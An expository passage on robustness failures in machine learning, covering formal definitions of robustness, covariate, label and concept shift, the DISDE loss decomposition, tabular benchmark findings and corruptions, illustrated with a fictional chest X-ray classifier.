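# Robustness Failures in Machine Learning: Distribution Shift, Attacks, Drift and Spurious Correlations

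## What counts as a robustness failure

In machine learning, robustness is a trained model's ability to stay accurate when the data it receives in use differ from the data its developers trained and tested it on. A robustness failure is a loss of accuracy caused by such a difference. For example, *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) describes a model for diagnosing diabetic eye disease that matched certified ophthalmologists during development. In a field study in Thailand, it could not grade many of the images because staff had taken them in poor lighting. People can also cause failures deliberately by altering inputs.

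### Training and testing

A predictive model is a function *f* that takes an input *x* and returns a prediction *f(x)*. For example, a hospital's engineers build a model that classifies chest X-rays as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". They have 100,000 X-rays of adults from the hospital's own wards, each with a label *y*, the radiologist's diagnosis. The example and its figures are fictional.

A loss function ℓ assigns a number to each prediction according to how bad it is. The simplest gives 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so that the average loss is the error rate, or one minus the accuracy. (For training itself, engineers usually choose a smoother loss that also penalises misplaced confidence.) Training is a search for parameters, the model's internal numbers, that make the average loss over the *n* training examples small:

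$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

What the engineers want, though, is a low loss on X-rays that nobody has taken yet. Write P for the training distribution, the probability distribution that produced the hospital's X-rays and diagnoses. The expected loss is the average over everything P could produce:

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(X), Y)]$$

Both quantities are averages. A kind of image that makes up one example in a thousand can add at most 0.001 to the error rate, so training puts little weight on classifying it correctly.

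A large model can memorise its training examples, so a low training loss is weak evidence of a low expected loss. Engineers therefore hold some data back. In the fictional hospital, they split the X-rays at random into 80,000 for training, 10,000 for choosing between versions of the model (the validation set) and 10,000 for a final test. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. If the classifier gets 800 of the 10,000 test images wrong, its test error is 0.08 and its accuracy is 92%.

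*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives three conditions under which a test error is a valid measure of the expected error. First, the test data must be independent of the model, so the model can't have been trained on them. Second, they must be independent samples from the same distribution, which is called the independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) assumption. Third, there must be enough of them. The margin of error around the 92% figure is about half a percentage point with 10,000 images, but about five points with 100.

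Developers weaken the independence condition when they repeatedly use the same test set, but the damage seems to be small. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared public and final rankings in over one hundred Kaggle competitions, where contestants repeatedly check their progress against one held-out set, and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. This finding does not show how models perform on data from a different source.

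The deployment distribution, Q, produces the inputs and correct labels that the model meets in use. The test error estimates the expected loss under P, but patients bear the expected loss under Q. The two losses are equal if Q equals P, which developers usually assume. A random split cannot check this assumption because it draws the training and test sets from the same source. Freiesleben and Grote add that statistical tests of the assumption need vast amounts of data when inputs have many dimensions, as images do, so developers mostly justify it from their knowledge of the field. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in their primer *Machine Learning Robustness*, think the assumption fails in most cases because real data are varied and practically endless, while a training set is finite. Any difference between P and Q is a distribution shift, whether it lies in the inputs, in how common each label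 is, or in how inputs and labels relate.

### A definition with four parts

Some distribution shifts do no harm. A definition of robustness has to say which shifts count and how much harm is too much, and Freiesleben and Grote build theirs around those two choices. It has four parts. The target *T* is whatever ought to stay stable. The modifier *M* is whatever changes. The domain *D<sub>M</sub>* is the set of changes under consideration, and the tolerance *α<sub>T</sub>* is the largest acceptable movement in the target. The target is robust to the modifier if and only if

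$$\text{for all } m \in D_M:\quad d_T\big(T,\; T \mid do(M)=m\big) \le \alpha_T$$

In other words, setting the modifier to any value in the domain moves the target from its original value by no more than the tolerance. The function *d<sub>T</sub>* measures how far the target moves. The *do* notation comes from the study of causation and stands for an intervention that deliberately sets *M* to *m*. The definition requires only that the target *would* stay within tolerance if someone carried out the intervention.

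Here the target is accuracy in deployment and the modifier is the distribution of the data, so the condition becomes

$$\mathrm{acc}_P(f) - \mathrm{acc}_Q(f) \le \alpha \quad \text{for every } Q \in D$$

This version counts only degradation, whereas the original uses a distance, which counts movement in either direction. Under the original, a large gain in accuracy would also break robustness. Ben Braiek and Khomh otherwise adopt the original definition but also count only degradation, which is the sensible reading for accuracy.

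Suppose the X-ray classifier, which scores 92% at its home hospital, scores 90% at a hospital with the same make of scanner, 85% at one with old portable machines and 70% at a children's hospital. With a tolerance of three points, it is robust if the domain contains only the hospital with matching scanners, but not if the domain also includes the one with portable machines. With a tolerance of eight points, it is robust across both, but not if the children's hospital is added. The claim that the classifier "is robust" therefore has no definite meaning unless the speaker names a domain and a tolerance.

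The words "for all" in the formula mean that every state in the domain counts equally, however unlikely, so failure at one hospital is enough to make a model "not robust". Freiesleben and Grote contrast this with uncertainty quantification, which weights scenarios by their probability and can give a reassuring result when a disastrous scenario is rare. If the domain included every possible distribution, no model that performs well at home would count as robust, because some distribution would always make it fail. For example, on a distribution with the same X-rays as at home but every label reversed, the classifier's accuracy is 8%.

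According to *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025), a technical report on neural networks adopted by the European standards bodies describes robustness as keeping up performance "under any circumstances". No system meets that definition if it is read literally. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of robustness from high-risk systems but, as Tamponi and colleagues point out, supplies no metrics or thresholds. They recommend asking in each case "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". The draft standard ISO/IEC 24029-3 partly addresses these questions by defining the related term "stability" as invariant output under *specified* perturbations.

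Relative definitions of robustness are common elsewhere. In signal processing, *Robust Processing and Learning* (2026) treats a system as robust when a cost function, such as a radar's positioning error, stays under a threshold for every value of an uncertain factor, such as the radar's location. Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, likewise refer to specified input changes and an acceptable tolerance. What tolerance is acceptable depends on the stakes. Freiesleben and Grote would set a much tighter one for a model that supports clinical decisions than for one that filters emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

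The choice of target matters just as much. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a DenseNet-121 neural network on X-rays from the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested it on X-rays from Stanford Hospital. One of their measures was the AUROC, the probability that the model scores a random patient who has a condition above a random patient who does not; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Averaged over eight conditions, it fell from 0.857 to 0.824, so the model passes if the tolerance is 0.05. But a hospital acts on alarms, and the model raises an alarm only when a score exceeds a threshold, which the researchers had tuned on NIH data. For edema, or fluid in the lungs, the share of true cases that the model flagged fell from 0.424 to 0.008, or one patient in 121. The model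 still tended to score edema patients above the others, with an AUROC over 0.82, but nearly all their scores were now below the threshold.

The domain needs the same care, because moving to another hospital can change several things at once. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, also took models from NIH data to Stanford data, but found a much larger drop than the one above. The AUROC of a related network, DenseNet161, fell from 0.921 to 0.516, barely better than chance. The two studies covered different conditions, prepared the data differently and used different kinds of test labels. Chapagai and colleagues used the consensus of several radiologists, whereas Rafferty and Rajan used labels that software had extracted from written reports, and two radiologists who checked a sample of such labels for them often disagreed.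 Neither study isolates the cause of the gap between their results. *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026), an analysis of a competition in X-ray classification, gives a similar reason for caution. Its two sources of X-rays differed in disease frequency, case mix, angle of view, resolution and brightness range as well as institution, so a gap in scores between them can't be attributed to the institution alone.

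### Robustness and ordinary generalisation

A model generalises, in the ordinary sense, if its loss is low on fresh data from P. Suppose an early version of the X-ray classifier had scored 99% on its training images and 71% on test images from the same wards. It would have overfitted, meaning that it had fitted chance patterns in the training set. This would not be a robustness failure, because the distribution did not change.

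Freiesleben and Grote treat generalisation as necessary but not sufficient for robustness, so a model that fails on fresh data from P does not count as robust. The formula alone would not exclude a poor model, because it compares a model's accuracy only with its own starting value. For example, a classifier that tosses a coin is right half the time at every hospital. Its accuracy never drops, so it satisfies the inequality with a tolerance of zero despite being useless.

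Many researchers instead use the term "out-of-distribution generalisation" for good performance on data from a distribution other than P, but Freiesleben and Grote object that the term doesn't specify which distributions it covers or how large a drop in performance would count as failure. Their objection is fair, though a researcher who specifies both can use either term.

The line between the two kinds of failure depends on what P refers to. Freiesleben and Grote imagine a COVID-19 detection model trained on data in which most of the positive cases were women, so the model learned to use anatomical signs of sex as evidence of infection. They discuss the case under ordinary generalisation because the sample did not represent the population. But a random split would reproduce the imbalance in the test set, and the test score would look fine. If P means the distribution that the data actually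 came from, including the imbalance, then the model generalises well over P and fails under Q. On that reading, the case is one of distribution shift, and no amount of further testing on data from P would reveal the drop in performance.

### Changes in the data and weaknesses in the model

The definition leaves open what goes wrong inside a domain. Ben Braiek and Khomh offer two lists. The first names changes in the data:

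- variation in the features of inputs, or in the look of objects, beyond what the model learned to handle
- natural distortion, for example from lighting
- malicious alteration by an attacker
- gradual drift, as social behaviour or economic conditions evolve

The second names weaknesses in the model:

- reliance on irrelevant patterns and spurious correlations that will not hold in use
- difficulty with edge cases, which training data underrepresent
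- susceptibility to attacks on inputs and to poisoned training data
- failure to keep up with drifting data

An observed failure usually pairs an entry from one list with an entry from the other, so the eight entries are not eight separate kinds of failure. Drift appears on both lists, once as a change in the data and once as the model's inability to follow that change. Ben Braiek and Khomh describe a model for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the surgical ink with which doctors had marked lesions they judged cancerous. This reliance improves the test score while the ink is present, but it causes errors on unmarked skin. The absence of ink would not have harmed a model that had learned the look of the lesion itself.

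The fictional X-ray classifier could fail in each of the ways below. Some details are realistic. Rafferty and Rajan report that breathing tubes and chest drains are often visible in X-rays from intensive care, and a model can treat them as signs of disease.

| Failure | How it would look in the X-ray classifier | Change in the data | Weakness in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural variation and distortion | A portable machine produces grainier images, and the classifier misses faint pneumonias. | More noise in each image | Dependence on fine texture |
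| Drift | A new virus spreads over three winters, its pneumonias look different, and accuracy sinks a little each month. | A gradual change in the disease | Parameters that stay fixed after training |
| Spurious correlation | Most pneumonia patients in the training data had a breathing tube, and the classifier misses pneumonia in patients who walk in without one. | Pneumonia without the tube | Reliance on the tube |
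| Edge case | The classifier misreads the X-ray of a patient whose heart lies on the right side. | Arrival of a rare input | Too few such examples in training |
| Attack on an input | A fraudster alters pixels too slightly for a radiologist to notice, and a healthy chest comes out as "pneumonia". | Malicious alteration | Sensitivity to small, well-chosen changes |
| Poisoning | An insider adds a grey square to several hundred training X-rays of pneumonia and relabels them healthy, and from then on the classifier clears any patient whose X-ray bears the square. | Tampering before training, then the square in use | A learned link between square and "healthy" |

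Two rows fit the pairing loosely. An edge case needs no distribution shift. The patient with the heart on the right may come from P itself, but so rarely that the error barely affects the average loss. A shift that brings more such patients makes the problem worse. Poisoning starts with a change to the training data, before there is a finished model that could have a weakness. Freiesleben and Grote leave it aside because they are concerned with changes at deployment, but their definition can cover poisoning if the training data serve as the modifier.

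## How a change in the data lowers accuracy

Most of these failures begin with a difference between the training distribution P and the deployment distribution Q. Two hospitals, for instance, may treat different patients, have different rates of disease or use different diagnostic criteria. Each difference affects a classifier differently, and a remedy for one can be useless against another. Statisticians tell them apart by splitting the joint distribution of inputs and labels into two factors and asking which factor changed.

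### Covariate, label and concept shift

Any joint distribution of inputs X and labels Y factors in two ways:

$$P(X,Y) = P(Y \mid X)\,P(X) = P(X \mid Y)\,P(Y)$$

The first product describes drawing an input and then a label for it. The second describes drawing a label and then an input typical of that label. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, used these products to bring order to a confused vocabulary. Among the earlier definitions of covariate shift that they collected, several required P(Y|X) to stay fixed and one required it to change. They proposed the following:

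- **Covariate shift:** the inputs change, so P(X) ≠ Q(X), but P(Y|X) = Q(Y|X).
- **Label shift**, which they call prior probability shift: the label frequencies change, so P(Y) ≠ Q(Y), but P(X|Y) = Q(X|Y).
- **Concept shift:** the relationship changes while the other factor stays fixed. Either P(Y|X) ≠ Q(Y|X) and P(X) = Q(X), or P(X|Y) ≠ Q(X|Y) and P(Y) = Q(Y).

Later authors usually speak of a Y|X shift whenever P(Y|X) changes, whether or not the inputs change as well.

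Moreno-Torres and colleagues argue that the kinds of shift that can occur depend on the direction of cause and effect. In credit card fraud, the user's behaviour determines the label (X→Y). In medical diagnosis, the disease produces the symptoms (Y→X). By their definitions, covariate shift occurs only in X→Y problems and label shift only in Y→X problems, while concept shift can occur in both.

The reason for this restriction is that a cause can become more or less common without changing how it produces its effects. Algebra doesn't require it, since both products are valid for any distribution. Suppose a faint shadow appears on 40% of X-rays of patients with pneumonia and 10% of X-rays of patients without it. If 20% of patients have pneumonia, then a patient with the shadow has it with probability 0.08/(0.08 + 0.08), or 50%. If an epidemic raises the share of patients with pneumonia to 50%,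 the probability becomes 0.20/(0.20 + 0.05), or 80%. The epidemic changes both P(X) and P(Y|X), although pneumonia looks the same as before. A label shift is therefore normally a Y|X shift too.

It can be hard to tell whether the label Y causes the input X or X causes Y. Pneumonia causes the shadow on an X-ray, but if the label is a radiologist's reading of that X-ray, the image determines the label. The same images can belong to a Y→X problem or an X→Y problem, depending on where the labels come from.

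Moreno-Torres and colleagues single out two causes of shift: biased selection of the training examples, and a difference in time or place between training and use. Lending data show the first cause, because a lender observes repayment only among the applicants it accepted, so its data leave out everyone it turned away.

### Label shift can leave accuracy unchanged

Moreno-Torres and colleagues illustrate label shift with a single numerical input *x*. In each class, *x* follows a bell curve with a variance of 0.5, centred on −1.5 for the negative class and 1.5 for the positive class. Half the training examples are positive, but in deployment 80% are.

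The best classifier predicts "positive" wherever a positive is more likely than a negative. With a share π of positives, the odds at *x* are

$$\frac{P(Y{=}1 \mid x)}{P(Y{=}0 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{(x+1.5)^2-(x-1.5)^2}{2 \times 0.5}\right) = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,e^{6x}$$

The threshold lies where the odds equal 1. In training, π/(1−π) is 1, so the threshold is 0. In deployment the ratio is 4, so the best threshold is −ln(4)/6, or about −0.23. Because negatives are rarer in deployment, accepting a few more false alarms to miss fewer positives improves accuracy.

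A model that keeps the old threshold misclassifies about 1.7% of positives and, by symmetry, 1.7% of negatives. Its overall error is therefore 1.7% whatever the mixture, so the label shift does not lower its accuracy. But the new threshold would reduce the error to 1.3%, and comparing the model's accuracy before and after the shift would not reveal this possible improvement.

The symmetry protects the model here. If engineers instead train it where 80% of cases are positive, it learns the threshold −0.23, which misses 0.7% of positives and raises false alarms on 3.6% of negatives. When they then use it where only half of cases are positive, its error rises from 1.3% to 2.2% because negatives are more common. In general, label shift lowers accuracy when it increases the share of classes that the model gets wrong more often.

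These are two separate kinds of harm. One is the drop in accuracy between P and Q. The other is regret, the gap between the model and the best model for Q. Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023), measure the second as a ratio:

$$\text{relative regret} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(f_P(X),Y)]}{\min_{f}\,\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(f(X),Y)]} - 1$$

Here *f<sub>P</sub>* is the model trained on P. In the original example the drop is zero, but the relative regret is about 30%, because the old threshold causes 1.7 errors for every 1.3 unavoidable ones. If the model outputs probabilities, engineers can correct it without retraining by multiplying its predicted odds by the ratio of the new class odds to the old ones, which is 4 in this case.

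### Covariate shift and the ideal rule

The ideal classifier picks the most probable label for each input, so it depends only on P(Y|X). A pure covariate shift leaves P(Y|X) alone and therefore leaves the ideal rule alone. It can still lower accuracy, because it changes how often the model meets each input. Write *r(x)* for the model's expected loss on input *x*. Under covariate shift this function is the same before and after, and

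$$R_Q(f) - R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{Q}[r(X)] - \mathbb{E}_{P}[r(X)]$$

The loss rises only if inputs with high *r(x)* are more common in deployment. It can be high for three reasons. The label may be uncertain even for an ideal classifier. The input may lie in a region that the training data barely covered, so the model's prediction is only a guess. Or the model may be too simple to express the true rule, in which case training makes it more accurate on common inputs and less accurate on uncommon ones.

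In an example of the last case, a species of plant thrives only on one to three litres of water a week, and a model can only predict that plants thrive above some cut-off. In the training garden, 45% of plants get less than one litre, 45% get one to three, and 10% get more. The best cut-off is one litre, which misclassifies only the overwatered 10%. In a rainy region where the shares are 20%, 20% and 60%, the same cut-off misclassifies 60% of plants, while predicting that no plant thrives would misclassify only 20%. A model with two cut-offs could have classified every plant correctly in both places.

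Moreno-Torres and colleagues illustrate covariate shift with an example that seems to contradict all this, but the example is inconsistent. The training inputs again form two clusters, one for each class, centred on −1.5 and 1.5. In the test data, the right-hand cluster moves to 0.5. They state that P(Y|X) is unchanged, yet they draw a new optimal boundary. If P(Y|X) were unchanged, an input of 0 would still be equally likely to belong to either class, and the boundary would stay there. The boundary moves to −0.5 only if the positive class moves with its cluster. In that case, the chance that an input of −0.5 is positive rises from 5% in training to 50% in the test data, which is a concept shift by their own definition.

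The error rates can be worked out for each reading, assuming equally large clusters:

| Change between training and deployment | Error with the old threshold | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Label shift: positives rise from 50% to 80% | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Covariate shift: the right-hand inputs move to 0.5 and P(Y\|X) stays fixed | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| Concept shift: the positive class moves to 0.5 | 12.8% | 7.9% |

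The covariate shift lowers accuracy by four points with zero regret, because many inputs now fall near 0, where no classifier could be sure of the label. Retraining on the same input could not recover those points. The concept shift both raises the lowest achievable error and adds regret.

When a covariate shift does cause regret, a standard remedy is importance weighting. Each training example counts in proportion to how much more common its input is in deployment:

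$$R_Q(f) = \mathbb{E}_P\!\left[\frac{q(X)}{p(X)}\,\ell(f(X),Y)\right]$$

where *p* and *q* are the densities of the inputs under P and Q. For the overwatered plants the weight is 60/10, or 6, and for the others it is 20/45, or about 0.44. The weighted training error of the one-litre cut-off is then 60%, and that of "no plant thrives" is 20%, exactly their errors in the rainy region. Training with these weights would pick the better rule.

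The equation holds only if P(Y|X) is the same in training and deployment and the training data cover every input that occurs in deployment. Weighting cannot make up for a group with no training examples. If a group has very few, each gets a large weight, so a handful of unusual cases can strongly affect the whole model.

### Splitting a loss of accuracy into three parts

Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside cases in which both factors change because they thought such cases were rarer and wrote that "we currently consider them impossible to solve". Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, start instead from the view that real shifts combine changes in X with changes in Y|X. Their method, DISDE, measures how much of a model's lost accuracy each change accounts for.

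Let *r<sub>P</sub>(x)* be the model's expected loss on input *x* when the label follows P(Y|X), and *r<sub>Q</sub>(x)* its expected loss when the label follows Q(Y|X). To isolate the effect of a changed relationship, one should compare the two functions on the same inputs. But *r<sub>P</sub>* has no meaning for inputs that never occur under P, nor *r<sub>Q</sub>* for inputs that never occur under Q. Cai and colleagues therefore compare them on a shared distribution S, made up of inputs that are common under both. Starting from the loss under Q minus the loss under P, they add and subtract the average of each function over S:

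$$\begin{aligned} R_Q(f) - R_P(f) =\;& \big(\mathbb{E}_S[r_P(X)] - \mathbb{E}_P[r_P(X)]\big) \\ &+ \mathbb{E}_S[r_Q(X) - r_P(X)] \\ &+ \big(\mathbb{E}_Q[r_Q(X)] - \mathbb{E}_S[r_Q(X)]\big) \end{aligned}$$

The first line is large if the inputs that P and Q share are harder than the typical training input. The second line is the Y|X shift, the extra loss on these shared inputs when their labels follow a new pattern. The third line is large if Q contains inputs that were rare or absent in training and the model performs poorly on them.

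Suppose an X-ray classifier was trained on data from a hospital where half the patients are under 40 and half are between 40 and 70. At a new hospital, half are between 40 and 70 and half are over 70. At the first hospital, the classifier errs on 4% of the youngest group and 12% of the middle group, or 8% overall. At the second, it errs on 20% of the middle group and 34% of the oldest, or 27% overall. Only the middle group appears at both hospitals, so S consists of that group. The 19-point loss in accuracy splits into 12 − 8 = 4 points from a larger share of the harder patients seen in training, 20 − 12 = 8 points from the Y|X shift, and 27 − 20 = 7 points from patients older than any seen in training.

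Real inputs seldom fall into three neat groups. Cai and colleagues define S by a density that is high only where both *p* and *q* are high:

$$s(x) \propto \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

Nobody can sample from S directly, but weighted training examples can represent it. Dividing the density of S by *p(x)* gives each example a weight proportional to *q(x)*/(*p(x)* + *q(x)*). In an even mixture of training and target inputs, that fraction is the probability that an input *x* came from the target. To estimate it, the analyst labels each input by its origin and trains an ordinary classifier, called a "domain classifier", to tell the two sources apart. Training losses then get the weight π(*x*), the classifier's estimated probability that *x* came from the target, and target losses get 1 − π(*x*). If a share α of the pooled data comes from the target, dividing both weights by (1−α)π(*x*) + α(1−π(*x*))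 corrects for any imbalance. In the hospital example, the domain classifier assigns every patient under 40 to the first hospital, so those patients get zero weight. For the middle group, its accuracy can be no better than 50%.

Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the split between the top and bottom lines is partly arbitrary because other choices of S are possible, but they report that the choice made little difference to their qualitative conclusions. The middle line also measures harm to one model rather than the size of the change in the world, so a large Y|X shift that doesn't affect the model's errors would barely change it.

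The main test of DISDE uses US census data. The researchers trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict whether people in West Virginia were employed. Its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland, and DISDE attributed much of the drop to a Y|X shift, a change in the relationship between the model's inputs and the outcome. The researchers knew this was correct because they had created the shift by leaving education out of the inputs. Marylanders have more schooling on average, and schooling affects employment.

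Leaving out a variable can create a Y|X shift even if the full relationship is identical everywhere. Suppose that in both states, among people with the same recorded features, 70% of graduates and 40% of non-graduates have a job. If 20% of the group are graduates in one state, 46% are employed there and the best guess is "not employed". If half are graduates in the other state, 55% are employed and the best guess is "employed". When Cai and colleagues added education to the West Virginian training data, the new model reached 70% accuracy in Maryland without being trained on data from there.

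Two of the census tests varied age to check the parts of DISDE's breakdown that concern inputs. A model trained only on people aged 25 or under scored 66% on the general population, and DISDE attributed most of the drop in accuracy to unfamiliar inputs. Training on new samples from all ages raised the score to 73%. In a milder version, where young people were overrepresented, more of the drop came from familiar but harder inputs, and reweighting the existing data was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%. The cause was known in advance in all three census cases, so they support DISDE's diagnoses more than they show how often each problem arises in practice.

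The same calculation works with any other variable in place of X. Using Y measures label shift, and using the internal features of a neural network can explain why a remedy failed. Cai and colleagues examined a domain-adversarial neural network, which learns features that look alike in training and target data, on satellite images taken years apart. The method reduced the loss from changes in the features, but the relationship between features and labels became less stable, and the network did no better on the target images than an ordinarily trained one.

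### Which shifts do the damage in tabular data

Tabular data consist of rows and columns, such as a person's age, job and working hours. Liu and colleagues applied DISDE to models that predict income, change of address and public health insurance from US census data, and to models of taxi journeys and road accidents. They compared 22 algorithms with 200 settings each, and used the best version of XGBoost, a popular tree-based model, to split the losses. These are the seven cases they selected:

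| Prediction task | Training → deployment | Accuracy drop (points) | Share due to Y\|X shift | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Change of address | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi journey time | New York → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Accident severity | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
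| Public insurance | 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income | Younger → older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

R² is the share of the variation in target accuracy, across all the trained models, that a straight line through their source accuracy accounts for. It is highest in the two cases where changes in the inputs dominate, one of which the researchers created by resampling Californians by age. In the other five, source accuracy predicts target accuracy poorly, so the model with the highest source accuracy may not be the best one to deploy. This limits the "accuracy on the line" pattern, which is known mainly from image models. However, the taxi case has the largest Y|X share but a higher R² than the accident case, so the share alone does not determine how well source accuracy predicts target accuracy.

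Liu and colleagues examined 169 source–target pairs, made up of 50 targets for each of three census tasks and 19 others. Among the pairs that lost more than eight points, Y|X shifts accounted for over half of the loss in 87.2% and over 60% of it in 70.2%. These figures come from the appendix, which is a better guide than the introduction because it sets out both the count and the calculation. In the introduction, they write that all 169 pairs lost more than eight points and that 80% of them owed the loss mainly to Y|X shifts.

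The documentation for the software package *WhyShift* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) covers a wider set of pairs and counts drops in accuracy of more than five points. Twelve of its settings move a census model from one state to each of 50 others, counting Puerto Rico as a state. Fewer than half of these 600 moves (283) lowered accuracy by more than five points, and Y|X shifts accounted for most of the loss in 255 of the 283, or 90%. Four moves from one year to a later one had drops this large, and changes in the inputs accounted for most of the loss in all four. The same was true of most of the large drops for accident models trained in Florida or Minnesota.

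The August 2025 version of the study, retitled *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), covers eight datasets instead of five, 172 pairs instead of 169, 45 methods instead of 22, and 90,000 model configurations instead of about 86,000. The 172 pairs are again the whole collection, not just those with large drops. Y|X shifts are still the most common kind.

The enlarged study also found that algorithms designed for robustness did no better than ordinary ones. Many of the robust algorithms use distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model for the worst distribution within some distance of P. The choice of underlying model and how its settings were tuned mattered more than how the researchers defined that distance. One explanation, from Namkoong's slides *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, is that the worst-case distributions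 do not match those of the real target states.

Zeng, Liu and colleagues, in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, reach the same conclusion from 7,650 pairs in three tabular datasets, and report that shifts in X dominate in image data. However, 7,650 is the number of ordered pairs among 51 places in three datasets, which suggests that they used the same three census tasks as the earlier study, and the two studies share two authors. There is strong evidence that Y|X shifts dominate when models move between American states, but this is still a conjecture for medical records or industrial data.

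Liu and colleagues give a reason to expect a wider pattern. A table usually omits things that affect the outcome, as with education in West Virginia, whereas an image usually contains most of what a person would need to label it. They make an exception for images with very unreliable labels. This may apply to chest X-rays, because radiologists often disagreed with the software-made labels that Rafferty and Rajan had them check.

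*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) found that source accuracy predicted target accuracy well across its tabular tasks, along a roughly straight line. This conflicts with the other benchmark's result, but the difference in tasks may be enough to explain the conflict. TableShift's accuracy gaps were also larger where label frequencies had changed more. A label shift changes P(Y|X), so DISDE, when applied to X, can report a Y|X shift that is at least partly a change in how common each label is.

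### Finding the people and features behind a drop

Finding where the relationship between features and outcome has changed can guide a repair. Liu and colleagues looked for such changes between California and Puerto Rico in the task of predicting whether a person earns over $50,000. They trained one model on Californian data and another on Puerto Rican data, weighting both datasets towards their shared distribution, and then fitted a shallow decision tree to the disagreement between the two models. For XGBoost, the tree identified college-educated people working about 35 to 49 hours a week in fields such as management, finance, law and education.

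Those jobs depend on communication, and most Puerto Ricans mainly speak Spanish, so the researchers added a feature for English proficiency, "ENG", from the census database. They report that the drop in accuracy shrank from 10.3 percentage points to 2.1, though the accuracies they print (81.4% and 71.8% before, 81.5% and 79.7% after) give drops of 9.6 and 1.8. The feature helped in Puerto Rico, where language was part of what differed, but brought no significant improvement when the Californian model was applied to South Dakota.

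Even in Puerto Rico, the repair removed most of the drop in accuracy but left much of the regret. In the paper's data, 89.4% of Puerto Ricans were below the $50,000 line, against 58.9% of Californians. Always answering "below" would be right about 89% of the time in Puerto Rico, compared with 79.7% for the improved model. The difference in label frequencies also means that language can't be the full explanation.

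The other remedy is to collect more labels from the target, and the decision tree can show where to collect them. Adding data from 250 Puerto Ricans in the group the tree had identified improved the five basic algorithms more than adding data from 250 chosen at random. Liu and colleagues present this as an illustration, not a rigorous test, and note that two of their algorithms easily overfitted the small target samples when used to search for such groups.

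Two methods from 2025 make such searches more systematic. SHIFT looks for subgroups in which a model's performance has decayed by an unacceptable amount, then tests whether shifts in particular variables explain the decay. SGShift assumes that a small number of features account for the change in P(Y|X), and uses feature selection to find those that explain the difference in performance between source and target. An analyst can then check whether, for example, a laboratory measurement has changed its meaning. But a search among recorded features cannot find one that is missing from the data, as English proficiency was. Liu and colleagues identified that feature by considering what the affected people had in common.

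### What unlabelled data cannot reveal

Labels from deployment are often scarce or late, while inputs are plentiful. Inputs alone are enough to train a domain classifier, which shows whether and where the inputs have changed. DISDE also requires the correct labels of target examples to estimate *r<sub>Q</sub>*.

If P(X) = Q(X) and only P(Y|X) has changed, the unlabelled inputs from deployment have the same distribution as the training inputs, so no test on them can detect the change, however many inputs we collect. Estimating accuracy from unlabelled data therefore requires an assumption about what stayed the same. Under covariate shift, we can estimate the loss in deployment by applying importance weights to the losses on labelled training data. Under label shift, we can estimate the new label frequencies from the model's predictions.

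Suppose an X-ray classifier flags 90% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of those without. At its home hospital, 20% of patients have pneumonia, so it flags 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 80%, or 26% of all patients. At a new hospital it flags 50%. If only the share of patients with pneumonia has changed (a label shift), that share must be (0.50 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10), or half, and the classifier is still 90% accurate. But the share might still be 20%, with a different scanner causing the classifier to flag 40% of healthy patients. It would then also flag 0.9 × 20% + 0.4 × 80%, or 50% of all patients, but its accuracy would be only 66%. Both explanations fit the 50% rate, but a modest sample of labelled X-rays could show which is right.

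*ODP Bench* (2025) is a benchmark of methods that predict a model's accuracy on unlabelled data from a new distribution. Most current methods did well on images with synthetic corruptions but generally failed on natural shifts. Adding blur or noise to a photograph rarely changes its correct label, so a synthetic corruption is close to a pure covariate shift. A natural shift may also change the relationship between inputs and labels.

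## Natural variation and distortion of inputs

An input can be hard for a model because something has degraded it or because it presents a familiar thing in an unfamiliar way. Noise, blur, fog, heavy compression and faulty sensors distort inputs, and researchers call such distortions corruptions when nobody intended harm. Natural variation covers a chair lying on its side, a dog in a painting or a question in unusual words. These inputs are undamaged, but the training data contained few like them. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018) made much the same distinction in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, where surface variation meant new styles of known objects and unexpected instances of known classes.

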